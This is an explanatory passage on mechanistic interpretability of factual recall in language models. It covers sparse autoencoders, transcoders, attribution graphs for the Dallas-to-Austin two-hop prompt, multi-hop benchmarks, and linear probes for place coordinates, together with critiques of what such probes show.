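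JumpReLU sets a strength to zero if it is below a learned threshold $\theta$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The decoder then adds up the directions $d_j$ of the active features, in proportion to their strengths:

$$\hat x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Training adjusts the matrices, biases and thresholds to minimize

$$L = \|x - \hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a\|_0$$

The squared distance between $x$ and $\hat x$ is the reconstruction loss. The sparsity penalty $\lambda\|a\|_0$ is proportional to $\|a\|_0$, the number of active features. Without this penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features for every activation without any of them representing anything in particular.

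The penalty also affects what the SAE leaves out. Each active feature adds $\lambda$ to the loss, so using one lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature that would reduce the squared error from 0.9 to 0.6 stays off. The information it would have carried remains in the error $\varepsilon = x - \hat x$, which has no label.

If we keep the error as a separate term, the sum is exact, and direct logit attribution works as before. With $w$ and $r$ defined as in the formula for heads and MLPs, an SAE on the last vector at "is" gives

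$$z_{\text{Paris}} = \frac{w \cdot b_{\text{dec}}}{r} + \sum_j \frac{a_j\, w \cdot d_j}{r} + \frac{w \cdot \varepsilon}{r}$$

Each active feature now has its own contribution to "Paris". To label a feature, researchers usually look at the texts where it is most active and the tokens it promotes most.

### Transcoders imitate an MLP

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes SAEs, which reconstruct activations, from transcoders, which imitate what an MLP does to its input. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder, but it reads the MLP's input and aims to reproduce the MLP's output:

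$$L = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

A transcoder makes a computation easier to trace because it replaces an MLP's neurons with features that each detect one pattern and write one vector. With two SAEs instead, one before the MLP and one after it, we might see "Texas" going in and "Austin" coming out, but the step between them would still run through thousands of polysemantic neurons.

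Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the strengths of the features that read from layer $\ell'$. If several MLPs in a row strengthen the same concept, a single feature can cover all of them, which makes the resulting explanation simpler. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million features.

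Substituting these features for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement predicted the same top token as the original on 50% of prompts. They tested only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match might be better on easy prompts like "The capital of France is". But errors build up from layer to layer, and 50% is too low for a replacement that is supposed to explain the original.

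### Building an attribution graph

For a single prompt, researchers can correct the errors. This is the basis of attribution graphs, which show how the active features influence each other and the output. Ameisen and colleagues build one as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and compute which transcoder features are active at each token.
2. Add the transcoder's errors back in, and hold the attention weights and normalization factors at their values from this run. The result is a local replacement model, whose output on this prompt is exactly the same as the original's.
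3. Create a node for each prompt token, active feature, error and likely output token.
4. Calculate how much each node adds directly to each later one.
5. Remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
6. Group features that seem to play the same role, and label the groups.
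7. Change the features in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

In step 4, the contribution of a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of all the direct paths between them, through attention heads and along the residual stream. Holding the attention weights and normalization fixed makes these paths linear, just as holding $r$ fixed does in direct logit attribution. A target's input is then the sum of its incoming contributions. Suppose a "Texas" feature with activation 4 has a weight of 0.5 towards an "Austin" feature, and a "capital" feature with activation 3 has a weight of 0.4. They contribute 2 and 1.2, and if error nodes add 0.3, the total is 3.5. Without "Texas", the graph predicts 1.5.

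*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the errors are specific to one input. The local replacement model for "The capital of France is" would therefore not match the original model if we changed France to Poland, so researchers have to build a new graph for each prompt.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Completing "The capital of France is" requires only one fact. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a two-hop prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. It could produce this answer by first working out that Dallas is in Texas, or it could have learned only that "Austin" often follows a question about capitals that mentions Dallas.

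They sorted the active features into groups, which they call supernodes:

- The "Texas" features respond to various topics connected with the state, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin.
- The "capital" features respond to the idea of a capital, and some do so in several languages. One is active on the words for "capital" in Turkish, Hindi, Indonesian and German.
- The "say a capital" features promote the names of capitals. One promotes US state capitals, and another is often active just before the capital of a country, such as Paris or Warsaw.
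- The "say Austin" features promote that one word. One of them responds to landmarks in central Texas, but Lindsey and colleagues put it here because promoting "Austin" is its most relevant effect on this prompt.

The remaining groups are for "Dallas" and "state". In the graph, the Dallas features and, to a lesser extent, the "state" features activate the Texas features, while the "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features then promote "Austin" together, both directly and through the "say Austin" features. The Dallas features also activate the "say Austin" features directly, so the graph contains both the two-step route and a learned association between Dallas and Austin.

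To test this in the original model, Lindsey and colleagues set one group at a time to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but barely affected "say a capital". The model then favoured other state capitals, giving Albany 34% and Sacramento 33%. This resembles the earlier toy sum, because without the state, only the push towards capitals in general remained. When they inhibited "say a capital" instead, the model continued with something other than a capital.

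They also replaced the Texas features with features from questions about other places:

| Place that replaced Texas | Multiplier on its features | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

Replacing Texas with California in the model's activations produces Sacramento, even though Dallas is still in the prompt. A learned link between Dallas and Austin shouldn't produce that answer on its own, so the model has an intermediate representation of the state that can determine the answer. Gurnee and colleagues' edits with J-lens vectors on two-hop questions support the same conclusion for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

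The experiments don't show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut. In these swaps, Lindsey and colleagues set the Texas features to −2 times their normal activation, which does more than remove them. If the features normally add 2 points to the logit of "Austin", setting them to zero lowers it by 2, but setting them to the negative value lowers it by 6, which could be enough to override a strong shortcut.

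The multiplier of 8 is also a reason for caution about places outside the US. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features may fit less naturally into the computation for this prompt. The result for China shows that the model can go from a country to its capital on this prompt, but only when activations are scaled far outside their normal range. The feature that is active before "Paris" and "Warsaw" is better evidence that the model uses some of the same features for questions about countries and US states.

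### Two-hop questions in general

Both the model and the method succeeded on the Dallas example. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are a biased sample. We need larger sets of questions to learn how often models can combine facts without writing out the steps.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-hop questions, which each need two to four facts. It also tested the models on each fact separately. The table gives the share of multi-hop questions that each model answered correctly, counting only those for which it got every separate fact right. The shares are calculated from the paper's counts.

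| Model | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 44% (233 of 531) | 27% (133 of 499) | 19% (42 of 220) |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% (609 of 1,029) | 41% (330 of 807) | 41% (275 of 672) |

Even the better model failed on about 40% of the two-hop questions for which it had both facts. The term for this in earlier research is the compositionality gap.

The order of the layers may explain part of it. To look up the capital of Texas, the model first has to retrieve "Texas", and if this happens late, the layers that could have supplied the capital may already have run. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which copying activations from later layers back into earlier ones improved the answers, which fits this explanation. But layer order can't explain every failure. According to the survey of earlier work in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), later layers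 often don't use the intermediate entity even when the model has retrieved it correctly.

Liu and colleagues also looked at when each entity becomes readable in questions the models got right. On two-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the intermediate entity was first readable at the subject around layer 5 on average, and the answer at the final token around layer 10. This order fits the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin. On four-hop questions the order reversed, with the answer readable at the final token around layer 4 and the first intermediate entity at the subject around layer 6. Liu and colleagues conclude that models often recall likely answers by association instead of taking the steps in order.

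Patchscopes inserts an activation into another prompt and lets the model continue from there. Like the Entity Lens, it may show an answer that the model retrieves only in this second run. This makes the very early layers hard to interpret, though the high failure rates don't depend on it.

Models can also fail when they don't have to recall anything. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test made up of seven short sentences. Three give birth years, three say that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and one asks about a birth year. With three possible answers, guessing scores 33.3%. Among models with up to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on up to a trillion tokens, only the largest transformers did noticeably better, at about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text to the question removed most of that advantage.

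These models are all small by current standards, so the strongest models may fail less often. But the results show that a model that correctly answers "What is the capital of France?" and "Which country is Lyon in?" may still get "What is the capital of the country containing Lyon?" wrong.

### The Dallas question in open models

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, hosts an attribution graph of the Dallas prompt for Gemma-2-2B in its *Circuit Tracer*. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) uses the site's tools to compare Dallas with Oakland in this model. Of 39 influential features in the Dallas graph, 25 (64%) behaved the same way with Oakland. These were mostly features for words like "capital" and "containing", and their average layer was 6.3. The features that didn't transfer, such as "say Austin", had an average layer of 16.4. The abstract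 gives 64% as the transfer rate of early features, but the figure covers all 39.

Some of this transfer may be automatic. Words such as "capital", "state" and "containing" come before the name of the city in the Dallas prompt, so the causal mask guarantees that the activations at those words are the same whichever city follows. That could help explain why Birardi measured an overlap of exactly 1.000 for the features that transferred. Birardi compared only one pair of cities and didn't change any features to test their effects, so the study adds little evidence that early features carry out a computation that works for any city.

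In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger support from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using ordinary MLP neurons instead of learned features. They calculated how much each neuron contributed to the answer to the Dallas question and found 257 with large contributions. They picked 23 of these whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into the same six groups as in Claude. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states.

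Arora and colleagues knew which groups they were looking for when they picked the 23 neurons, so the matching labels aren't independent evidence. The effects on the output are stronger evidence. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

If ordinary neurons work this well, it's fair to ask what the learned features add. Arora and colleagues compared the two on subject-verb agreement, where a model must choose, for example, "are" over "is" after "The parents". They kept a small set of neurons or features, replaced the rest with their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference remained:

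$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the gap between the logits of the two verbs, $C$ is the model with only the chosen set intact, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything averaged. If the gap is 6 in the full model, 1 with everything averaged and 5 with the chosen set, faithfulness is (5 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 80%. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, comparable to SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they measured the MLP's output, after the second matrix had mixed the neurons together. Measuring before that matrix made the required set about 100 times smaller.

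But a small set isn't always easy to understand. The Dallas group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the "say Austin" group includes one that responds to words ending in "un". The neurons still have several meanings, and you need context to tell which one matters. The comparison also used SAEs on a grammatical task, so it doesn't show whether neurons match cross-layer transcoders on facts.

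### Known and unknown names

Other features reflect whether the model has information about a name. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they looked for SAE features whose activity at the last token of the name separated the two groups. A feature's score was the fraction of known names on which it was active minus the fraction of unknown ones, or the reverse. A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85 as a marker of unknown names.

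The best features worked for all four types of name and were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "San Francisco", and another was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the made-up city "Anthon".

To test whether these features matter, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the residual stream of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

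Here $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. Adding the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names of each type. It also made the model decline to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. In one example, though, the model refused to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, until the feature was added, and then it gave August 1, 1994. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

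The added vectors were about twice as long as the activation, and a change that large can disrupt a model in many ways. Removing the unknown-name direction gives better evidence. When Ferrando and colleagues changed the chat model's weights so that no component could write to that direction, the model refused much less often. They had found the features in the base model, before any training to refuse, so the refusal training probably used a signal that already existed.

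The unknown-name feature also reduces the attention that later heads pay to the name. In Geva and colleagues' account, these heads extract facts, so the feature may interfere with recall as well as trigger a refusal. For "The capital of France is", an active known-name feature would show that the model recognizes France, but not that it has the right capital. Ferrando and colleagues required only two correct facts to count a name as known, and a model can recognize a name without being able to recall every fact about it.

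### What the graphs leave out

An attribution graph can't show this effect on attention, because it holds the attention weights fixed. It can show that a head carried information from "France" to "is", but not why the head attended to "France". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this gap. It is a large one for factual recall, because where the heads attend is part of how the model finds the answer.

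The errors leave another part of the computation unexplained. In Birardi's full graph of the Dallas prompt, 72% of the influence on the answer ran through features, and the other 28% passed through error nodes, which have no interpretation. The smaller graph of labelled groups accounted for 57%. A graph can therefore show a clear path through Texas and still be an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer.

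The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. Arora and colleagues mention two known problems, splitting and absorption. In splitting, a larger dictionary breaks one feature into several narrower ones, so "France" might become French politics, French food and French geography. In absorption, a specific feature takes over cases that a general one should cover. The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose a dictionary represents Paris with a "France" feature and a "city" feature, which together add $2\lambda$ to the penalty. If the dictionary has room for a "Paris" feature that reconstructs the activation equally well, that feature adds only $\lambda$, and "France" may then stay off in texts about Paris. An inactive "France" feature therefore doesn't prove that the activation contains nothing about France, and inhibiting this feature may leave much of the information in place.

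Labels also introduce some judgment, and the name of a group in a diagram can be a poor guide to what the group does. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the human labels for the neuron groups in the capitals task. They gave each label to a language model, asked it to predict how the group would behave, and correlated the predictions with the actual values. For predicting which prompt tokens activate a group, human and machine-written labels had similar average correlations, 0.78 and 0.77. For predicting which output tokens a group promotes, the human labels scored 0.65 and the machine-written ones 0.81. The label "Texas" scored 0.95 on outputs, but "say a capital", which is explicitly about outputs, scored only 0.52. The comparison favours the machine-written labels because the researchers generated several for each group and kept the one with the highest score.

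The most basic problem is that the graph describes the local replacement model, not the original. The two models have the same output by construction, so matching outputs can't show that they work the same way. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies similar graphs to an image generator, explains that tests have to use the original model because experiments on the replacement would agree with the graph by definition. Ameisen and colleagues report that the results of such tests generally agreed with their graphs in direction, with some deviations. But some tests on the original are also partly circular. In the Dallas experiments, Lindsey and colleagues held activations at their changed values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer match the graph. They therefore put the most weight on changes in the model's answer.

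Another approach is to make the model itself simple enough that it needs no replacement. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. Their circuits are often small enough to draw in full on a whiteboard, and they hold across inputs rather than for a single prompt. These models are less capable, though, and training them is so expensive that the researchers doubt anyone will ever build frontier models this way. The researchers have only preliminary results on using sparse models to explain an existing one, so learned features and neurons remain more practical for a model that already answers "Paris".

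## Training probes to read facts about a place

To train a probe, a researcher chooses a known property, such as a city's latitude, and fits a simple model that predicts it from the language model's activations. A sparse autoencoder instead finds whatever features best reconstruct the activations, and people name those features afterwards. Because researchers choose the property in advance, they can use probes to look for information that never shows up as a likely next word. Llama-2 is unlikely to follow "Paris" with "48.9 degrees north", but its activations may still contain the latitude.

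### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

The best-known probes for geography come from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through Llama-2 and saved the residual stream at the last token of each name. Each saved vector is a row of a matrix $A$, and the place's true latitude and longitude are the matching row of $Y$. Ridge regression then finds the probe's weights:

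$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda\|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

The first term is the squared error on the training places, and the second is a penalty on large weights. Suppose each activation is a single number, and the training data has two places, one with an activation of −1 that lies 10 degrees south of the average latitude and one with an activation of 1 that lies 10 degrees north of it. The formula gives a weight of $20/(2+\lambda)$, which is 10 without a penalty and 5 if $\lambda$ is 2. A vector in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, and the probe has a weight for each of them, so without a penalty it could fit many chance patterns in the training data.

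The usual score for such a probe is $R^2$, which compares its errors on new places with the errors from always guessing the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

Cairo, Madrid and Prague lie at about 30, 40 and 50 degrees north. If a probe predicts 33, 40 and 45, its squared errors sum to 34, while guessing the average of 40 each time gives 200. $R^2$ is then 1 − 34/200, or 0.83. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does worse than guessing the average scores below zero.

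### A map from Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark built three datasets of places and three of dates. The table gives $R^2$ on held-out items for probes that read activations 60% of the way through the layers. The last column is for a more flexible probe, a neural network with 256 neurons.

| What the probe predicts | Llama-2-7B, linear | Llama-2-70B, linear | Llama-2-70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
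| Coordinates of places in the US | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The probes' scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking for the latitude and longitude in the prompt made almost no difference, so the model seems to compute this information whenever it reads the name. That fits the earlier finding that Pythia looks up an athlete's sport from the name alone. The nonlinear probe was hardly better than the linear one, which Gurnee and Tegmark take as strong evidence that the model represents the information linearly, or at least that it can be decoded linearly.

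They conclude that language models have the "basic ingredients of a world model". They also raise the main objection. Suppose the model has one direction for "is in France", another for "is in Poland" and so on, but represents nothing about where these countries lie. A probe could multiply the France direction by 46 and the Poland direction by 52, which would place every French town at 46 degrees north and every Polish one at 52. The predictions would look like a map, but the probe would have learned where the countries lie from the coordinates in its training data.

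To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country, then tested them on that country. They measured proximity error. For Lyon, this is the fraction of all places that the probe puts closer to Lyon's real location than it puts Lyon itself. Random guessing scores 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out of training. The probes usually put a missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong position.

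If the model represented only each place's country, the probe shouldn't be able to do even this, because it would have no weight for the missing country. Gurnee and Tegmark call the result weak evidence that the model itself represents space, and note that a hierarchy of groups could also explain it. If the model has a direction for "is in Europe", for example, a probe trained without French towns can still place them near other European towns.

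### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe may also get its answers by memorizing its training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this, using probes that read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They created a control task by assigning each word a random part of speech that stayed the same everywhere, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe has to memorize them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

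A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's high score is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, because it did nearly as well on random labels. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 numbers to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy.

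The choice of control task matters too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, which makes memorizing unusually effective. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probing method looked the least selective by this measure, although its other tests pointed the opposite way. It questions the assumption that random labels can't be recovered from the representation. A representation that identifies each word already contains what a probe needs to assign that word its random label.

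Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes on places left out of the probes' training data, so memorizing names can't explain the map from Llama-2. A control task that gave every place random coordinates would have made any probe look selective, even one that read only the country, because no probe could have predicted those coordinates for names outside its training data.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, uses a better control for this case. Its probes predict whether patching an activation from a written-out chain of reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. One of its controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes beat these controls by 0.28 and 0.26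 on average, on a ranking score where chance is 0.5. The equivalent for geography would shuffle coordinates among places in the same country. A probe that reads only the country would do about as well on the shuffled data as on the real data.

### A map from word associations

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) examined how much of the map depends on the country and how much is available without a language model. For the second question, Barenholtz used static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it in text. The vector for "Paris" reflects that "Paris" often appears near "French" and "Seine", but no network processes the name in context. He averaged the vectors of the words in each place name and trained the same kind of ridge probe on Gurnee and Tegmark's places, using their training/test split.

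These averages reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates, depending on which of three sets of vectors he used. His probes on Llama-2-7B reached 0.87 to 0.88, close to the published figure. The static vectors therefore achieved more than half of the language model's $R^2$.

Averaging word vectors also identifies places poorly, because it can't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas and it mixes the associations of every word in a longer name. Barenholtz therefore tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article, trained on the words and articles around links to it. The table compares the methods on the 5,984 test places that have such a vector. Within-country correlation measures how well a probe orders places inside each country, after subtracting the country's average from both the predictions and the true coordinates.

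| Source of the vectors | $R^2$ (latitude / longitude) | Within-country correlation | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average over words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| fastText, average over words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 3,038 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average over words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per place | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
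| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Barenholtz says that the static vectors for identified places match Pythia-2.8B. They do on $R^2$, but Pythia's median error is only half as large. $R^2$ depends on squared errors, so one error of 4,000 km counts as much as 16 errors of 1,000 km. Pythia seems to place most names much more accurately than the static vectors do but to make some very large errors.

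Some of the associations behind the static map are easy to recognize as clues to a place's region. Barenholtz looked for the words whose vectors are most similar to those of place names further east or west. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and western ones to words such as "UCLA" and "Purdue". Southern places were closer to "Mozambican" and "dengue".

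#### Knowing only the country

The paper's most important comparison is with an "oracle" that uses no vectors. Barenholtz gave it the true country of each place and had it guess the average coordinates of that country's training places. It scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2-7B. Countries are small compared with the distances between them, so putting Lyon and Lille at the same point lowers the score very little.

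An $R^2$ of 0.88 is therefore no evidence of a map with any detail inside countries. Barenholtz removed the variation within countries from Llama-2-7B's predictions by replacing each one with the average prediction for the place's true country, and $R^2$ rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The pattern is stronger for years of death. Knowing the century gives an $R^2$ of almost exactly 1, and no method ordered people within a century with a correlation above 0.14.

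But the weak ordering within countries is partly a result of how the probe works. The probe minimizes total error, and about 96% of the variation in latitude is between countries, so using directions that separate Lyon from Lille would reduce that error very little. Barenholtz also removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on what remained. The within-country correlations for Llama-2-7B rose from 0.35 to 0.55 and from 0.23 to 0.53, so the activations contain a good deal more information about position within a country than the original probe used.

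Static vectors account for only part of this. When Barenholtz also removed what the static vectors could predict, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 after removing the same amount of variation at random. Gurnee and Tegmark's US dataset, which Barenholtz doesn't analyse, also suggests this, since an $R^2$ of 0.80 within one country requires more information than the country alone. It may not require much more than the state, though. Gurnee and Tegmark put a state or province before about a quarter of the names in the world dataset, as in "Iowa's Dallas County".

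#### Holding out a continent

If a model had one consistent map, a probe trained on four continents should be able to locate places on a fifth. Barenholtz held out each of five continents in turn. The $R^2$ of the Llama-2-7B probe fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, so its predictions were less accurate than guessing the average coordinates of the held-out places every time. Every other representation also scored below zero.

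Part of this failure is unavoidable, because without the Americas the training data has very few places with far western longitudes. The probe's median error on American longitudes was 152 degrees. But Africa lies within the range of latitudes and longitudes that the other continents cover, and the median error there was still 19.5 degrees of latitude, or about 2,200 km. With an ordinary random split, it was about 3 degrees.

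This is hard to reconcile with a single linear map of the world in Llama-2-7B. It is easier to explain if the model represents regions and the probe learns each region's location. The model could also have a consistent map in a form that a linear probe can't extend to new areas. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) looks for representations of this kind in the same model. It fits smooth curves and surfaces to the activations for 29,503 works and 17,381 US places, instead of assuming that each coordinate corresponds to one straight direction.

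#### What Barenholtz concludes

Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding, even on new items, doesn't show that a language model has an internal model of the world, because fixed word associations support much of the same decoding. He doesn't claim that language models lack such a model. He reports similar results for two other published claims. Static vectors separated descriptions of pain from control sentences with a ranking score of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models and 0.5 for chance. For 41% to 51% of stories, static vectors also identified which of twelve emotions the story described, although the instructions for writing the stories had banned the emotion's name. This test used new stories because the original ones weren't available.

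The comparison has limits, most of which he states. Llama-2-7B was the largest language model he tested, and larger ones may have more detailed maps. Each Wikipedia2Vec vector is already assigned to a specific place, while a language model has to work out the place from its name. The vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, which is the source of the place names. Comparing vectors also can't show whether a model uses the information they contain.

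For future work, he suggests testing items whose location differs from what their associations imply. Réunion would be a good case because it is part of France and its people speak French and use the euro, but it lies in the Indian Ocean, over 9,000 km from Paris. A probe that reads mostly French associations should put it in Europe.

### Linear readout from random features

Static vectors still come from training on text. An argument from October 2026 goes further and shows that even a network with random weights can allow accurate linear probes. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, start from a known result about random features. If a network computes enough random nonlinear functions of its input, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth function of that input. The number of features that is enough, with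 probability at least $1-\delta$, is

$$d \ge \frac{k K^2 B^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}$$

where $k$ is the number of properties to read, $K$ is the largest value a feature can take, $B$ measures how complicated the properties are as functions of the input, and $\epsilon$ is the error allowed. None of these terms depends on training. A high $R^2$ could therefore mean that the network has organized its activations around the coordinates, or only that the activations are rich enough for a probe to construct them.

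Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests to separate these cases:

- Reverse predictivity. Instead of predicting the coordinates from the activation, predict the activation from the coordinates, and measure how much of its variation this explains. Suppose an activation contains two coordinates and 98 unrelated numbers, all with the same variance. A probe reads the coordinates perfectly, but they explain only 2% of the activation.
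- Spectral concentration. Find the directions along which the activations vary most, and check whether position along them is a linear function of the coordinates.
- Generalization. Train the probe under one condition, and test it under another.

They checked the tests in a simulation where they knew the answer. They drew points from a square, encoded each point's two coordinates with 256 fixed random waves, and fed the result to networks with up to 1,024 output features. They left some networks with their random starting weights and trained others to predict the coordinates, with or without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. For the generalization test, they trained the probes on points near the centre of the square and tested them on points further out.

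| Network with 1,024 features | Ordinary $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Spectral concentration | $R^2$ on outer points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | about 1 | 1.00 |
| Trained, without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | about 1 | 1.00 |
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The ordinary probe doesn't distinguish the three networks, since it was nearly perfect at about 100 features even with random weights. Reverse $R^2$ separates them best, and it also shows that two networks trained on the same task can differ in how much of their activation is used for it.

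The other experiments use vision models. On drawings of people and animals, a probe on DINOv3, an image model from Meta, read the objects' positions with an $R^2$ of 0.88. The same architecture with random weights reached 0.33, or 0.66 with a better-chosen penalty. The reverse $R^2$ was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the random one. Training made the positions much more prominent, but most of the activation's variation was still unrelated to them. Larger versions of DINOv3 had a higher ordinary $R^2$ and a lower reverse $R^2$, probably because they represent more things besides position.

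Kutluozen and colleagues suggest running these tests on the space and time probes for language models, but applying their results to Llama-2 is an inference, and part of the argument fits language models poorly. A random network can only make available what its input already determines. The pixels of a drawing determine where each object is, and the simulated input is a disguised form of the coordinates, but the letters of "Lyon" don't determine its latitude. A language model with random weights would therefore provide little information about where a new place is, apart from what a probe could infer from words the name shares with other names. So when a probe uses Llama-2's activations to locate places it wasn't trained on, the model must have learned something about geography in training.

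The more modest part of the argument does apply, because a linear readout of latitude doesn't show that latitude is one of the main ways the model organizes its activations. In Barenholtz's results, country membership accounted for a fifth to a quarter of the variation in the activations for places. Coordinates vary almost entirely between countries, so they probably explain at most roughly that much. We should expect this, since the model also has to use the vector at "Paris" to answer questions about museums, mayors and football. Kutluozen and colleagues accept that low scores rule out only a linear representation that dominates the activations. A model that represented geography faithfully on a curved surface would also score low.

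### Information the model may not use

Even when the information comes from the model, the model may not use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in BERT, an older language model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used from the activations, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

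| Property removed from the last layer | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named-entity type | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

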